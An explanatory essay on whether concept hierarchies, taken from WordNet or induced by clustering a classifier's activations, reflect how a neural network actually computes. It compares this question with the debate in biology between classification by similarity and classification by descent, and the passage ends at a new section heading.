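# Whether concept hierarchies imposed on a neural network reflect how it computes

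## What a concept hierarchy claims about a network

A concept hierarchy places each concept under a more general one, such as cat under mammal and mammal under animal. It is usually a tree, with the most general concept at the root and the most specific ones at the tips, although some hierarchies let a concept have more than one parent. Researchers use these hierarchies to explain what a neural network does. If a network labels a photograph "cat", they may offer the path "animal, then mammal, then cat" as an account of how the network reached that label.

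The account may not correspond to anything inside the network, even though it is easy to follow, partly because it agrees with what most people already believe about cats. The tree may come from a dictionary compiled without reference to the network, or from a clustering program that would have produced a tree from any table of numbers. Distinguishing a tree that describes the network from one that only looks sensible requires a few definitions, starting with what a network does when it picks a label.

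### How a classifier picks a label

A neural network is a long sequence of simple arithmetic steps. Training on examples sets its weights, the numbers that govern those steps. An image classifier is a network that takes in the pixels of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list of classes. CIFAR-10, a small benchmark, has ten classes, including cat, dog, bird and airplane.

The network computes in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. A layer's list, called its activations, is the network's representation of the picture at that stage. A list of numbers can serve as the coordinates of a point, so we can measure the distance between the representations of two pictures. The distance is small when the lists are nearly the same.

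By the last layer the picture has become a list *h* of, say, 512 numbers. This layer holds one weight vector per class, each also 512 numbers long. To score class *k*, the network multiplies its weight vector *w*ₖ with *h*, entry by entry, and adds up the products (most networks also add a constant for each class):

score(*k*) = *w*ₖ · *h*

A standard formula called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one, and the class with the highest probability is the answer. Suppose a picture gets a score of 7 for cat, 6 for dog, 2 for bird and 1 for plane. Softmax turns these into 72.6%, 26.7%, 0.5% and 0.2%.

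The final layer computes all four scores in the same multiplication. It has no weight vector or score for "animal" or "vehicle", and it does not choose a broad group before choosing within it. Anyone who explains the answer with a tree is therefore making a claim that the network's design does not guarantee. The claim could still be true, since earlier layers might separate animals from vehicles, but that would be something this particular network learned, and it needs evidence.

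### Trees from the dictionary

Most of the trees that researchers compare with networks come from WordNet, a Princeton University database of English words. Miller (1995), in *WordNet*, describes its basic unit as a set of synonyms that share one meaning. Each set of nouns points to a more general set, its hypernym, so sugar maple points to maple, maple to tree, and tree to plant. Because a set usually has only one hypernym, Miller notes, these pointers organise the nouns into a hierarchy. ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs, uses this hierarchy to organise its pictures, so every ImageNet class has a position in WordNet. A tree of this sort is a semantic taxonomy, built from the meanings of the labels without examining any network.

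WordNet is only roughly a tree. Some nouns have several hypernyms, which makes it a graph without loops. *Hypernym Bias* (2025), a study of how image classifiers change during training, uses both the full graph and a version simplified to a tree. *Making Better Mistakes* (2019), a study of how serious a classifier's errors are, prunes the graph by keeping the longest path from each class to the root. This puts some classes in odd places. Bubble, traffic sign and traffic lights fall under "sphere" and "sign", which WordNet counts as abstract concepts.

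Distances within the tree are also unreliable. WordNet has more than 82,000 sets of nouns, and some branches run much deeper than others, so, as *Visual Concept Ontology for Image Annotations* (2014) points out, it is hard to quantify how related two sets are. Even a defensible number may be irrelevant. *Combinaison d'information visuelle, conceptuelle, et contextuelle pour la construction automatique de hierarchies* (2013) notes that whale is 7 nodes from human in WordNet and 11 from shark. Those distances fit zoology, but a program that has only photographs has every reason to put the whale next to the shark.

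*NBDT* (Wan, Dunlap and colleagues, 2020), which introduced neural-backed decision trees, raises the same objection, using birds as an example. WordNet places bird nearer to cat than to plane because a bird is an animal, but photographs of birds and planes often both have sky in the background.

### Trees from the network

An induced hierarchy is instead built from the network's own weights, representations or errors. Wan and colleagues clustered the weight vectors of the last layer. *Explaining, Verifying, and Aligning Semantic Hierarchies in Vision-Language Model Embeddings* (Schwalbe, Keser and colleagues, 2026) clusters the average representation of each class in models that place pictures and text in one shared space. Errors can also be used, by treating two classes as close when the network often confuses them.

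Concept hierarchies are usually built with agglomerative clustering. *MultiDendrograms* (Gómez, Montiel and colleagues, 2012) describes the steps. Every class starts in its own group. The program merges the two closest groups, calculates the merged group's distance to each of the others, and repeats until one group remains. Versions of the method differ in how they measure this distance. Average linkage uses the mean distance over all pairs with one member in each group.

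A hierarchy based on meaning groups the classes cat, dog, bird and plane by pairing cat with dog first, then adding bird because it is also an animal, and adding plane last. This gives the tree (((cat, dog), bird), plane). The middle column below shows the distances between the four classes in a hypothetical network.

| Pair | Distance in the network | Distance read off the induced tree |
|---|---|---|
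| cat, dog | 1 | 1 |
| bird, plane | 2 | 2 |
| cat, bird | 4 | 4.5 |
| dog, bird | 4 | 4.5 |
| cat, plane | 5 | 4.5 |
| dog, plane | 5 | 4.5 |

Cat and dog are closest, at distance 1, so they merge first, at height 1. The merged pair is 4 from bird and 5 from plane, but bird and plane are only 2 apart, so they merge next, at height 2. The distances between members of the two remaining groups are 4, 4, 5 and 5, so the groups merge at the average, 4.5. The induced hierarchy is ((cat, dog), (bird, plane)), which now groups bird with plane instead of with cat and dog.

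The standard measure of how well this tree summarises the distances it was built from is the cophenetic correlation. The cophenetic distance between two items is the height at which the tree first joins them, which the documentation of the Python library SciPy defines as the distance between the two clusters being joined. The right-hand column of the table lists these heights, and the cophenetic correlation is the ordinary correlation between the two columns. Both columns average 3.5. The products of each pair's two deviations from that average sum to 12.5, and the squared deviations sum to 13.5 for the network's distances and 12.5 for the tree's. The correlation is therefore 12.5 / √(13.5 × 12.5), or about 0.96. *Hierarchical cluster analysis*, a university textbook chapter, treats 0.92 as high.

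In the same test, the dictionary tree's distances correlate with the network's at about 0.60 when its joins are at heights 1, 2 and 3. That is clearly worse than 0.96, but well above zero even though the tree has bird in the wrong place. Nearly all of the correlation comes from having cat and dog next to each other, so a semantic taxonomy can get a respectable score from one obvious pair.

If all six distances are instead 3, every class is equally far from every other, and there is no grouping to find. The program still returns a tree, because it merges the closest two groups and has to pick a pair even when all of them tie. Fernández and Gómez (2008), in *Solving Non-uniqueness in Agglomerative Hierarchical Clustering Using Multidendrograms*, describe the traditional remedy as an arbitrary rule for breaking ties, and the resulting hierarchy depends on that rule. Gómez and colleagues quote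 in full the rule used by the statistics package SAS, which was based on the order of the data. If a file lists cat, dog, bird and plane in that order, this rule produces (((cat, dog), bird), plane), which is exactly the dictionary tree, even though the data have no structure. If the file lists plane first, then cat, bird and dog, plane pairs with cat. Four classes allow fifteen different two-way trees, and any of them can result when all distances are equal.

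All three joins sit at height 3, and the cophenetic correlation is undefined because neither column varies. Both are signs of trouble, but a drawing that shows only the branching hides them. The variable-group method of Fernández and Gómez merges all tied groups at once, so here it would accurately show a single four-way join.

Near-ties cause the same problem as exact ties and are harder to spot. If the six distances are 3.01, 3.02, 3.04, 3.04, 3.05 and 3.05, in the order of the table, the four classes are practically equidistant. Yet average linkage gives the same tree as in the worked example, and the cophenetic correlation is again 0.96, because rescaling every distance or adding a constant to all of them changes neither the grouping nor the correlation. If the differences of a few hundredths are noise, the tree reflects only that noise. A high cophenetic correlation shows that the tree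 fits the distances, but not that the distances contain meaningful groups. Testing for such groups requires a comparison with chance, such as Greenacre's permutation test in *A simple permutation test for clusteredness*, which checks whether a set of objects clusters more than random data would. Studies of concept hierarchies often use a shuffled control, repeating the same test with the hierarchy's labels or branches scrambled.

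### Three ways for a tree to match

A tree that passes such a check may still match the network in one respect and not in another. Three respects matter, and arguments about hierarchies go wrong when people treat evidence of a match in one respect as evidence of a match in another.

A tree matches a network's similarity structure when classes that are close together in the tree are also close together in the network's representations. Cophenetic correlation measures this. The tree matches the network's outputs when following it gives the same answers as the network, including its mistakes. It matches the network's computation when the network has internal states that play the role of the tree's inner nodes, so that changing those states changes the answers as the tree predicts.

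A concept hierarchy can match the similarities between a layer's activations even if the network doesn't use the feature that produces those similarities. For example, a layer might have five units. One reads 10 for any animal and 0 for any vehicle. Each of the other four stands for a single class (cat, dog, plane or truck) and reads 1 for that class and 0 otherwise. Cat and dog are then about 1.4 apart, as are plane and truck, while any animal is about 10.1 from any vehicle. Clustering separates animals from vehicles perfectly because of the animal unit. But if the later layers give that unit a weight of zero and use only the other four, setting it to 0 for a picture of a cat would still leave the answer as "cat".

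*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) gives three criteria that a pattern of activations must meet to count as representing a property. The activations must carry information about the property. The network must use that information, so that removing it harms performance. It must also be possible to insert false information about the property and make the network respond as if it were true. The animal unit meets only the first criterion.

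If a network's activations lack information about a concept, that is some evidence that the network does not use it. Zaeem and Komeili (2021), in *Cause and Effect*, retrained a copy of a network's later layers to detect a concept in the activations that reach them. They argue that if the retrained copy cannot detect the concept, the concept cannot have influenced the network's answer. A copy that succeeds shows only that the later layers could have used the concept.

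Agreement in outputs is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose a tree pairs cat with plane and dog with bird, and each inner node takes the highest score among the classes beneath it. The earlier picture scored 7 for cat, 6 for dog, 2 for bird and 1 for plane. Following the larger number from the root, 7 beats 6, then 7 beats 1, and the answer is "cat". Any of the fifteen trees would give the network's answer on every picture, because the highest class score is passed up to every node above that class. A tree can also reproduce the probabilities. The branch with cat and plane gets 72.8%, cat gets 99.7% of that, and the product is 72.6%, cat's original probability. So a nonsensical tree can reproduce a classifier perfectly, including its mistakes. A surrogate tree, meaning a decision tree that runs in place of a network or its last layer in order to explain it, often scores its inner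 nodes by some other rule. It can then disagree with the original, which makes agreement more informative, but still only about the answers.

The same point applies to structures other than trees. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) describes two small systems with identical outputs. In one, four noisy units feed back into each other, while in the other, signals only run forward along a chain. Someone who sets the inputs and reads the outputs at the systems' normal response delay cannot tell them apart, however many trials they run. Recording one internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 on which system it is after about 17 trials, and recording all four units gives the same odds after about four trials.

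Showing that a hierarchy matches a network's computation requires access to the network's internal states, and usually more than recording them. The direct test is an intervention, a deliberate change to an internal state. Suppose the hierarchy's top fork separates animals from vehicles, and a researcher has found the state that supposedly represents that fork. Switching it from "animal" to "vehicle" while the network processes a picture of a cat should push the answer towards "plane" or "truck". If the answer changes to "dog" or stays the same, the fork is not part of how the network computes.

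### Faithfulness and plausibility

People who judge explanations by eye tend not to make any of these distinctions. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. Earlier work had often conflated the two. The worst outcome may be an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the program's reasoning.

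Jacovi and Goldberg also argued that asking people cannot settle whether an explanation is faithful. If people understood the model, "interpretation would be unnecessary"; because they don't, their approval measures plausibility. Showing that people work better with the explanation doesn't settle the question either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the better-looking highlights and make better decisions, though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, lists faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness to the user as separate qualities. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that high plausibility can hide a lack of faithfulness when language models explain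 their own answers.

Semantic taxonomies are especially prone to this. A tree from WordNet is plausible before anyone has looked at the network, because people wrote it to reflect what words mean. The induced tree in the worked example puts bird beside plane, which looks like an error, but it fits the invented network much better. Names also make a tree seem more plausible. Wan and colleagues labelled each inner node of their induced trees with the nearest WordNet ancestor shared by the classes below it, so a node over cat and dog becomes "mammal" regardless of why the two were grouped. Schwalbe and colleagues matched each inner node to the closest entry in a bank of concepts, and one of their trees grouped bird and deer under "avifaunal".

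If people's approval is no guide, another measure is needed, and researchers have mostly judged trees by their outputs. Jacovi and Goldberg report that when an explanation can make its own predictions, researchers measure its fidelity, the degree to which it mimics the model's decisions. Zaeem and Komeili fitted a tree of concepts to a network's outputs and called its agreement with those outputs "faithfulness accuracy". Schwalbe and colleagues use an even looser measure, the tree's accuracy divided by the ordinary classifier's. If each is right on 90% of pictures, the ratio is a perfect 1, but they may be wrong on different pictures and so disagree on 20% of them.

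Jacovi and Goldberg identified the assumption behind fidelity, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. They stated it without defending it, and the pair of systems with identical outputs and different interiors is a counterexample. One direction of the assumption still holds in practice. A tree that gives different answers from the network has certainly misdescribed it somewhere, so a test on outputs can refute a hierarchy even though it cannot establish one. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a check on an explanation has to be able to refute it. Getting a tree from a clustering program is not such a check, since the program always returns one.

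Some researchers judge an explanation only by how well it accounts for a model's outputs. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) says a faithful explanation should "help an observer predict how the model will behave on ...". By that standard, a concept tree could be faithful even if nothing inside the network corresponds to it, and that may be enough for a user who wants to anticipate mistakes. But people usually take "animal, then mammal, then cat" to mean a sequence of steps. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness from explanatory faithfulness. Behavioural faithfulness means that the explanation and the model produce the same outputs. Explanatory faithfulness means that the explanation's intermediate states closely match the model's intermediate activations, layer by layer, over a specified range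 of inputs.

The words "closely" and "some specified range" are deliberate. Jacovi and Goldberg called a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and asked for degrees of faithfulness instead. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) includes such degrees in its mathematical framework for comparing a simple account of a system with its detailed workings. Part of a hierarchy can therefore match the network even if the rest does not. For example, a network might separate animals from vehicles in an internal state that one can find and switch, but have nothing inside it that corresponds to "mammal".

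## Classification by similarity and by descent in biology

Long before anyone built trees from tables of distances for neural networks, biologists were doing so with average linkage, the method that paired bird with plane in the worked example. Robert Sokal and Charles Michener published it in 1958, and biologists call it UPGMA (unweighted pair-group method of arithmetic averages). These trees set off a dispute that lasted for decades. Some biologists thought a tree based on resemblance was the best classification anyone could get, while others wanted a tree of descent and argued that resemblance is often a poor guide to it. In effect, they disagreed about whether a tree that fits how alike things are also describes the process that made them alike. The same doubt applies to a tree built from a network's activations.

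### Three schools and three animals

Sokal and Peter Sneath led the school of phenetics. Pheneticists record as many characters as possible for each species. A character is any observable trait that varies, such as the number of toes. They give every character equal weight, calculate the overall similarity of each pair of species, and run a clustering program on the results.

The German entomologist Willi Hennig introduced cladistics in a 1950 book. A cladist groups species by common ancestry, so that each group consists of one ancestor and all its descendants. The evidence for a group is a shared derived character, a trait that first appeared in the group's ancestor and that its descendants inherited. Evolutionary taxonomists such as Ernst Mayr wanted a classification to reflect both descent and how much each lineage had changed.

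These aims conflict even when we classify only a crocodile, a lizard and a bird. The table lists five characters for each, with a salamander for comparison.

| Character | Salamander | Lizard | Crocodile | Bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart chambers | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Main source of body heat | outside | outside | outside | inside |
| Forelimbs | legs | legs | legs | wings |
| Feathers | no | no | no | yes |
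| Teeth | yes | yes | yes | no |

The crocodile matches the lizard on four characters out of five. It matches the bird only on the heart, and the lizard and the bird match on none. If each mismatch adds 1 to the distance, crocodile and lizard are 1 apart, crocodile and bird 4, and lizard and bird 5. Average linkage joins crocodile and lizard first and adds the bird at height 4.5.

A cladist first asks which version of each trait is older. The salamander's ancestors split off before the other three lineages separated from one another, so a trait that it shares with some of them was probably present in the common ancestor of all four. Legs, teeth, featherless skin and dependence on outside heat are all old by this test. The crocodile and the lizard kept these traits, but two animals can keep the same old traits without being close relatives. Feathers, wings, a toothless beak and internal heat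 are new, but only the bird has them, so they can't show which animal is its nearest relative either. The only new trait that two of the animals share is the four-chambered heart, which the crocodile and the bird both have.

Counting changes gives the same result. If the crocodile and the bird are closest relatives, the traits in the table require five changes, one for the heart and four on the way to birds. If the crocodile and the lizard are closest, they require six, because the four-chambered heart must have appeared twice, or appeared once and then disappeared in lizards. Many cladists use parsimony, which means choosing the tree that requires the fewest changes. A difference of one change would be weak evidence by itself, but fossils and DNA also show that crocodiles are more closely related to birds than to lizards.

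Mayr's school, the evolutionary taxonomists, could accept that order of branching and still class the crocodile with the lizard, as reptiles, because birds have changed so much since the split. They required the members of a group to come from a single common ancestor, but allowed the group to leave out descendants that had become very different. The resulting groups look like the pheneticists', so nobody could tell from the groups alone whether a clustering program or a judgement about descent had produced them.

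### The argument over ancestry

The pheneticists' best argument was that nobody observes ancestry. Darwin had conceded this in *On the Origin of Species* (1859), where he wrote that "we have no written pedigrees" and that naturalists must infer descent from resemblances. On this view, a cladist who declares one trait ancestral and another derived is guessing at the history that the classification should reveal. Measuring everything and weighting it equally avoids the guess, and other people can repeat the procedure and get the same tree.

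Classification by resemblance is also useful for identifying plants in the field, where people need to know which ones look alike, whatever their ancestry. Some plants hybridise or pick up genes from distant species, so their ancestry doesn't form a tree. In such cases, a summary of similarities may mislead less than a tree of descent.

The cladists replied that overall similarity lumps together likenesses with different causes. Two species may share a trait because they inherited it from a common ancestor (homology) or because it evolved separately in each, often because they live in similar ways (convergence). African golden moles look and dig much like European moles, but they are more closely related to elephants. Whether a likeness is homologous or convergent also depends on how the trait is described. A bird's wing and a bat's wing are homologous as forelimbs but convergent as wings.

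Traits kept from a distant ancestor can mislead as badly as convergent ones. In the 1980s Charles Sibley and Jon Ahlquist compared birds by the overall similarity of their DNA, and their 1990 classification put a large set of songbirds into one group, the Corvida. Later analyses split that group into many separate, ancient lineages that looked alike because they had all kept features of the first songbirds. But later work confirmed another group in the same classification, which joined ducks and geese with chickens and their relatives.

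Homology is itself a hypothesis, as the pheneticists insisted. Oyston, Wilkinson and colleagues (2022) note in *Molecular phylogenies map to biogeography better than morphological ones* that convergence is common even in characters that pass some of the usual tests of homology and that biologists had treated as homologous for decades. Cladists reply that although ancestry cannot be observed, hypotheses about it can be tested by comparing characters. If species descend from common ancestors, their derived characters should fall into nested groups. A trait that conflicts with the groups supported by most other traits has probably evolved more than once.

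In the late 1970s and 1980s, the pattern cladists, including Norman Platnick and Colin Patterson, drew on both sides by keeping Hennig's nested characters without assuming that common ancestry explained them. They accepted evolution, but Platnick argued in 1979 that a classification can test theories about the evolutionary process only if biologists construct it independently of those theories. Otherwise the theories have already shaped the data they are meant to explain. Critics answered that no observation is free of theory and that a classification without ancestry has little point. The position has few supporters today.

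Platnick's demand for independence is still sound and applies directly to networks. Suppose a researcher uses WordNet to decide which groups of classes to look for in a network, finds a feature for each, and reports that the network's features form WordNet's tree. The agreement is partly a result of how the researcher chose the groups. It would mean much more if the researcher had found the features without using WordNet, or had searched just as hard for the groups in a scrambled tree.

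### Overall similarity depends on what one counts

Pheneticists and cladists disagreed about whether overall similarity reveals descent, but a more basic problem is whether overall similarity exists as a quantity at all. The philosopher Nelson Goodman attacked the idea in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972). Any two things share at least one property and no two things share all of them, so similarity would have to depend on how many properties they share. Goodman objected that any two things share exactly as many properties as any other two, provided that every possible class of things counts as a property.

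Satosi Watanabe proved a version of this in 1969 and called it the theorem of the ugly duckling, because it implies that an ugly duckling and a swan are as similar as two swans. Blumson's *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* sets out the proof using predicates, which are descriptions that are true of some things and false of others. Two predicates count as the same predicate if they must be true of exactly the same things.

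With only the crocodile, the lizard and the bird, we can check every possible predicate. A predicate is either true or false of each animal, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.

| True of | Example |
|---|---|
| none of them | has six legs |
| crocodile only | is a crocodile |
| lizard only | has a three-chambered heart |
| bird only | has feathers |
| crocodile and lizard | has teeth |
| crocodile and bird | has a four-chambered heart |
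| lizard and bird | is not a crocodile |
| all three | has a backbone |

Each pair of animals shares exactly two of the eight properties. The crocodile and the lizard both have teeth and a backbone. The crocodile and the bird both have a four-chambered heart and a backbone. The lizard and the bird both have a backbone, and neither is a crocodile.

The same reasoning works for any number of things. With *n* things there are 2ⁿ predicates. A predicate that two given things share must be true of both, but it can be true or false of each of the other *n* − 2, so every pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² predicates. Blumson also measures similarity as a proportion, dividing the number of properties two things share by the number that at least one of them has. In the example, each animal satisfies four predicates and shares two of them with each of the others, so the proportion is two out of six, or one third, for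 every pair. Wikipedia's *Ugly duckling theorem* also counts predicates that are false of both animals as agreements, which raises the number of agreements to four out of eight for every pair.

The five-character table favoured grouping the crocodile with the lizard because it included one row of this second table four times. Body heat, forelimbs, feathers and teeth all separate the bird from the other two animals. A pheneticist would reply that these four traits could have varied independently. That is a sensible reason to count them separately, but it is a reason for a particular weighting. Giving every character on a list equal weight still involves a choice, because someone decided which characters to list.

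Philosophers have tried to avoid this problem by denying that every predicate corresponds to a real property. Blumson shows that this often fails. Excluding predicates that are true of nothing leaves the counts unchanged, because no two things share them. If only the most specific predicates are allowed, each thing satisfies exactly one, and no two different things share any property. Blumson proposes still counting shared properties, but weighting them by how natural or important they are. Goodman had considered importance and thought it too changeable to help. He points out that at an airport check-in, a passer-by may notice the luggage's shape and colour, while the pilot cares about its weight and the owner about its destination. Which bags are most alike depends on who is comparing them and why.

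Biologists meet the problem whenever they list characters. In an example from Oyston and colleagues, the list has one entry for whether an animal has a limb and others for the shapes of the limb's bones, so losing the limb changes many entries at once. *Parsimony, not Bayesian analysis, recovers more stratigraphically congruent phylogenetic trees* attributes such dependence partly to subjective choices of characters and partly to traits that are linked by function or development.

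In a network, the list of traits to compare seems to come ready-made, since a layer's activations are a fixed set of numbers, but how much each number should count in the comparison is still a choice. Suppose the last layer receives two numbers. The first is 1 for cat and bird and 0 for plane, while the second is 0 for cat and 2 for bird and plane. Bird is 1 away from plane and 2 away from cat, so clustering pairs bird with plane. Multiplying the first number by 10 for every picture, and dividing every class's weight on that number by 10, leaves every score and answer the same. But bird is now 10 away from plane and still 2 away from cat, so clustering pairs it with cat.

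Many networks allow this change because they use a common type of unit that passes on positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Multiplying the weights and the constant that feed into such a unit by 10 makes its output ten times larger. The two versions of the network compute the same thing by the same steps, yet their induced hierarchies differ. Whoever draws the tree therefore has to justify the scale used to measure distances, for instance by how strongly a change in each number affects the scores.

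Another of Goodman's examples applies to the inner nodes of a tree. One disc is half red and half blue, a second is half blue and half yellow, and a third is half yellow and half red. Any two share a colour, but no colour is common to all three. A clustering program that uses only the distances between pairs would put the discs in one group. Similarly, an induced hierarchy can join several classes under a node even though no single feature is common to all of them.

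### Testing the methods on a known family tree

To find out how often similarity clustering goes wrong in practice, biologists needed a case where they knew the family tree beyond doubt, as Macmillan's biology textbook explains. In 1992 David Hillis, James Bull and colleagues made one in the laboratory by splitting the descendants of T7, a virus that infects bacteria, into separate lineages at planned points. To speed up the virus's evolution, they grew it in conditions that cause mutations and repeatedly let very few individuals found the next generation, so that mutations became permanent quickly whether or not they were useful (Bull 2003).

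Biologists could then reconstruct the tree from the surviving lineages and compare it with the real one. *Exploring tree-building methods and distinct molecular data* (Sousa, Zé-Zé and colleagues, 2008) reports that all the methods recovered the true tree. But the test was easy because the branching was completely symmetric.

Sousa and colleagues therefore grew a tree from the same virus that was harder to reconstruct, with branches of very different lengths and fourteen lineages at its tips. After every five cultures, they picked a single spot of virus to start the next round, and at each planned fork they used one spot to infect two separate lines. They then read 4,824 letters of DNA from each lineage. Their error score is the number of inner branches that appear in only the true tree or only the reconstructed one, so it ranges from 0 for a perfect reconstruction to 22.

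They also simulated evolution along the same tree 100 times, using mutation rates estimated from the real viruses, to see how often each method should succeed. The table gives both results for four methods. Neighbour joining also works from distances, but allows some lineages to change faster than others. Maximum likelihood searches for the tree that makes the observed DNA most probable under a model of mutation.

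| Method | Error score on the real viruses' DNA | Simulations in which it found the true tree |
|---|---|---|
| UPGMA (average linkage) | 0 | 4% |
| Neighbour joining | 4 | 43% |
| Parsimony | 4 | 30% |
| Maximum likelihood | 4 | 54% |

On the real viruses, plain similarity clustering (UPGMA) beat the more sophisticated methods. If the simulations are right, this was mostly luck, since it should happen about 4% of the time. UPGMA did badly when Sousa and colleagues gave it the genes one at a time, and over all their DNA data, it and neighbour joining had the largest total errors. The 4% is a rough figure, because the other methods all misplaced one branch of the real tree that they never misplaced in the simulations. Even so, it is hard to see the single success as support for UPGMA.

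UPGMA does poorly on such trees because it assumes that every lineage changes at the same rate, known as a molecular clock. When this holds, the species that separated most recently are also the most similar, so clustering by similarity recovers descent. Sousa and colleagues tested for a clock in the combined DNA and rejected it. Huelsenbeck and colleagues found that UPGMA performed well only when the branches had similar lengths.

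The crocodile, lizard and bird are a small example of the same failure. Four of the five changes happened in the lineage leading to birds, so the crocodile still looks like the lizard. The tree that pairs the crocodile with the lizard fits the distances well, with a cophenetic correlation of 0.97, but the crocodile is more closely related to the bird.

Convergence also occurred in the virus experiment, and it undermines the pheneticists' hope that using enough characters will cancel out the misleading ones. Besides reading DNA, Sousa and colleagues recorded where 36 enzymes cut the virus's genome, each at a particular short sequence. The sequence for one of them, Sau3AI, is rare in T7, but many places in the genome are a single mutation away from it, and the chemical they used tended to cause exactly those mutations. Different lineages could therefore gain the same cutting site independently.

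Sau3AI accounted for 131 of the new sites, and the other 35 enzymes together accounted for 144. The error scores ranged from 2 to 6 with all the enzymes included, from 0 to 3 without Sau3AI, and from 4 to 10 with Sau3AI alone. The extra characters made the trees worse because their errors all came from the same cause.

A similar problem could arise in a network. If many of a layer's units respond to blue backgrounds, adding more of these units to the comparison will only strengthen the link between bird and plane, whether or not the network uses that link.

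### Trees from anatomy and trees from molecules

Most species have no laboratory record of their descent, so biologists have to test a tree against evidence that wasn't used to build it. Oyston and colleagues used geography. Related species often live near one another, because they spread from the same place or because a new sea or mountain range divided their ancestors. A more accurate tree should therefore place species from the same region closer together.

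They collected 48 pairs of published trees, mostly of land and freshwater vertebrates but also of insects and plants. Both trees in a pair covered the same species, but one was based on anatomy and the other on molecules such as DNA. To measure how well each tree fit geography, they randomly reassigned the species' ranges to its tips 10,000 times. On their preferred scale, 0 means the real ranges fit no better than the average random assignment, and 1 means a perfect fit. The random reassignment follows the same idea as the shuffled control in studies of concept hierarchies.

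The molecular trees had a median score of 0.153 and the anatomical trees 0.108. Both scores are low, but the difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.002). 65% of the molecular trees and 54% of the anatomical trees fitted the actual ranges significantly better than the shuffled ranges. Oyston and colleagues conclude that when the two kinds of tree conflict, the molecular one is more likely to be right, other things being equal.

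That conclusion is about kinds of data and doesn't show whether phenetics or cladistics is better, since either school can use anatomy or DNA. Molecular trees may also have done better partly because they used more data. The median anatomical tree used 91 characters and the median molecular tree more than 2,200, although molecular trees still did better after adjusting for factors including the number of characters per species.

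Comparing the trees with the fossil record gave a different result. For 23 of the pairs, there were enough fossils to test whether species that branch off earlier in the tree also appear earlier in the rocks. The median scores were 0.838 for molecular trees and 0.826 for anatomical ones. The difference was not significant, but with only 23 pairs, the test could easily have missed a small one.

Geography can also mislead. Unrelated species in similar surroundings may evolve similar bodies, which would make a mistaken anatomical tree match where the species live. *Is geography an accurate predictor of evolutionary history*, a study of a millipede family, found that neither anatomy nor geography alone predicted the molecular tree well. The closest match was an older tree whose makers had considered both.

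Molecular trees are sometimes wrong too. Several early ones grouped centipedes and millipedes with spiders and their relatives, which conflicted so strongly with anatomy that biologists named the group "Paradoxapoda". So they re-examined how they had modelled the DNA and which species they had sampled.

Independent evidence like this is useful even when no single source is decisive. A second clustering of the same activations adds little support for a concept hierarchy drawn from them, but the hierarchy gains more support if it also predicts which classes the network confuses. That result still needs to be compared with results from shuffled trees, since even among the molecular trees in Oyston and colleagues' sample, about a third fit geography no better than chance.

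### From history to working mechanism

The biologists' dispute has no exact counterpart in networks, because classification by descent describes history. Crocodiles and birds can share an ancestor without any organ in a living crocodile representing that ancestor or its descendants as a group. But someone who uses a concept hierarchy to explain a network's answer is claiming something about what happens inside the network while it labels a picture.

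Class labels have no ancestry. In CIFAR-10, for example, people chose the ten names, and cat and dog did not split from an earlier class. Biologists can usually assume that a true tree of descent exists, even if some plants and microbes complicate it by exchanging genes, and can ask which method gets closest to it. Nothing guarantees that a network has a true tree of concepts. Training does give it a history, and it may learn to tell animals from vehicles before it learns to tell cats from dogs, but this doesn't establish that the trained network makes those distinctions in the same order.

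However, researchers have much better access to a network than biologists have to the past. Hillis's team could control the history of a virus, but nobody can alter the ancestor of crocodiles and birds to see what happens to its descendants. Researchers can record every activation in a network, change any one of them and run the same picture again. They can also run their own version of the virus experiment by training a network on artificial data with a known hierarchy built into it.

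The philosopher Richard Boyd's theory of natural kinds suits this situation better than a theory of descent does. Natural kinds are groupings, such as gold or tigers, that seem to exist in nature and not just in our habits of naming. Boyd argued that many are homeostatic property clusters, in which properties regularly occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. Tigers, for instance, resemble one another partly because they breed with one another and develop in similar ways. Similarity still matters on this view, but things belong to the same kind because of the mechanism that makes them similar.

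Craver (2009), in *Mechanisms and natural kinds*, examines what this view commits us to. We should split a kind in two if separate mechanisms produce its cluster of properties, and merge two supposed kinds if one mechanism produces both. Suppose a network's activations for cats, bears, dolphins and whales all lie close together. If one internal state raises the scores of all four classes, "mammal" is a reasonable name for that state. But if a fur detector raises the scores of cats and bears while a separate detector for smooth grey bodies raises those of dolphins and whales, the rule would split "mammal" into two kinds, however close together the activations lie.

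Defenders of Boyd's view can object that the rule is too strict, because several mechanisms usually work together to maintain a biological kind. The objection also applies to networks. The fur detector and the smooth-body detector might both feed into a later state that is the same for all mammals, and splitting the group would then miss that shared state.

Craver argues that human conventions help determine which mechanisms define a kind, when two mechanisms are of the same type, and where one mechanism stops and another begins. If so, mechanisms can't provide a wholly neutral way to decide which kinds are real. Onishi and Serpico (2021), in *Homeostatic Property Cluster Theory without Homeostatic Mechanisms*, examine two attempts to defend Boyd's theory against this problem and find that both have drawbacks.

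Assis and Brigandt discuss a different objection. Some biologists doubt that species can be kinds of this sort, because a mechanism that holds a cluster of properties steady would seem to stop the species from evolving. This objection hardly applies to a trained network, because its weights usually stay fixed while it is in use.

Craver's doubt applies to neural networks too. A researcher who claims to have found a network's "mammal" state has to decide whether it is one unit, a pattern across a whole layer or a path through several layers, and the network has no marked boundaries to settle this. But the choice of boundary doesn't determine the result of the experiment. Once the researcher has specified which activations make up the state, changing them either shifts the scores of the mammal classes together or doesn't.

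## Theories of why training produces hierarchical representations

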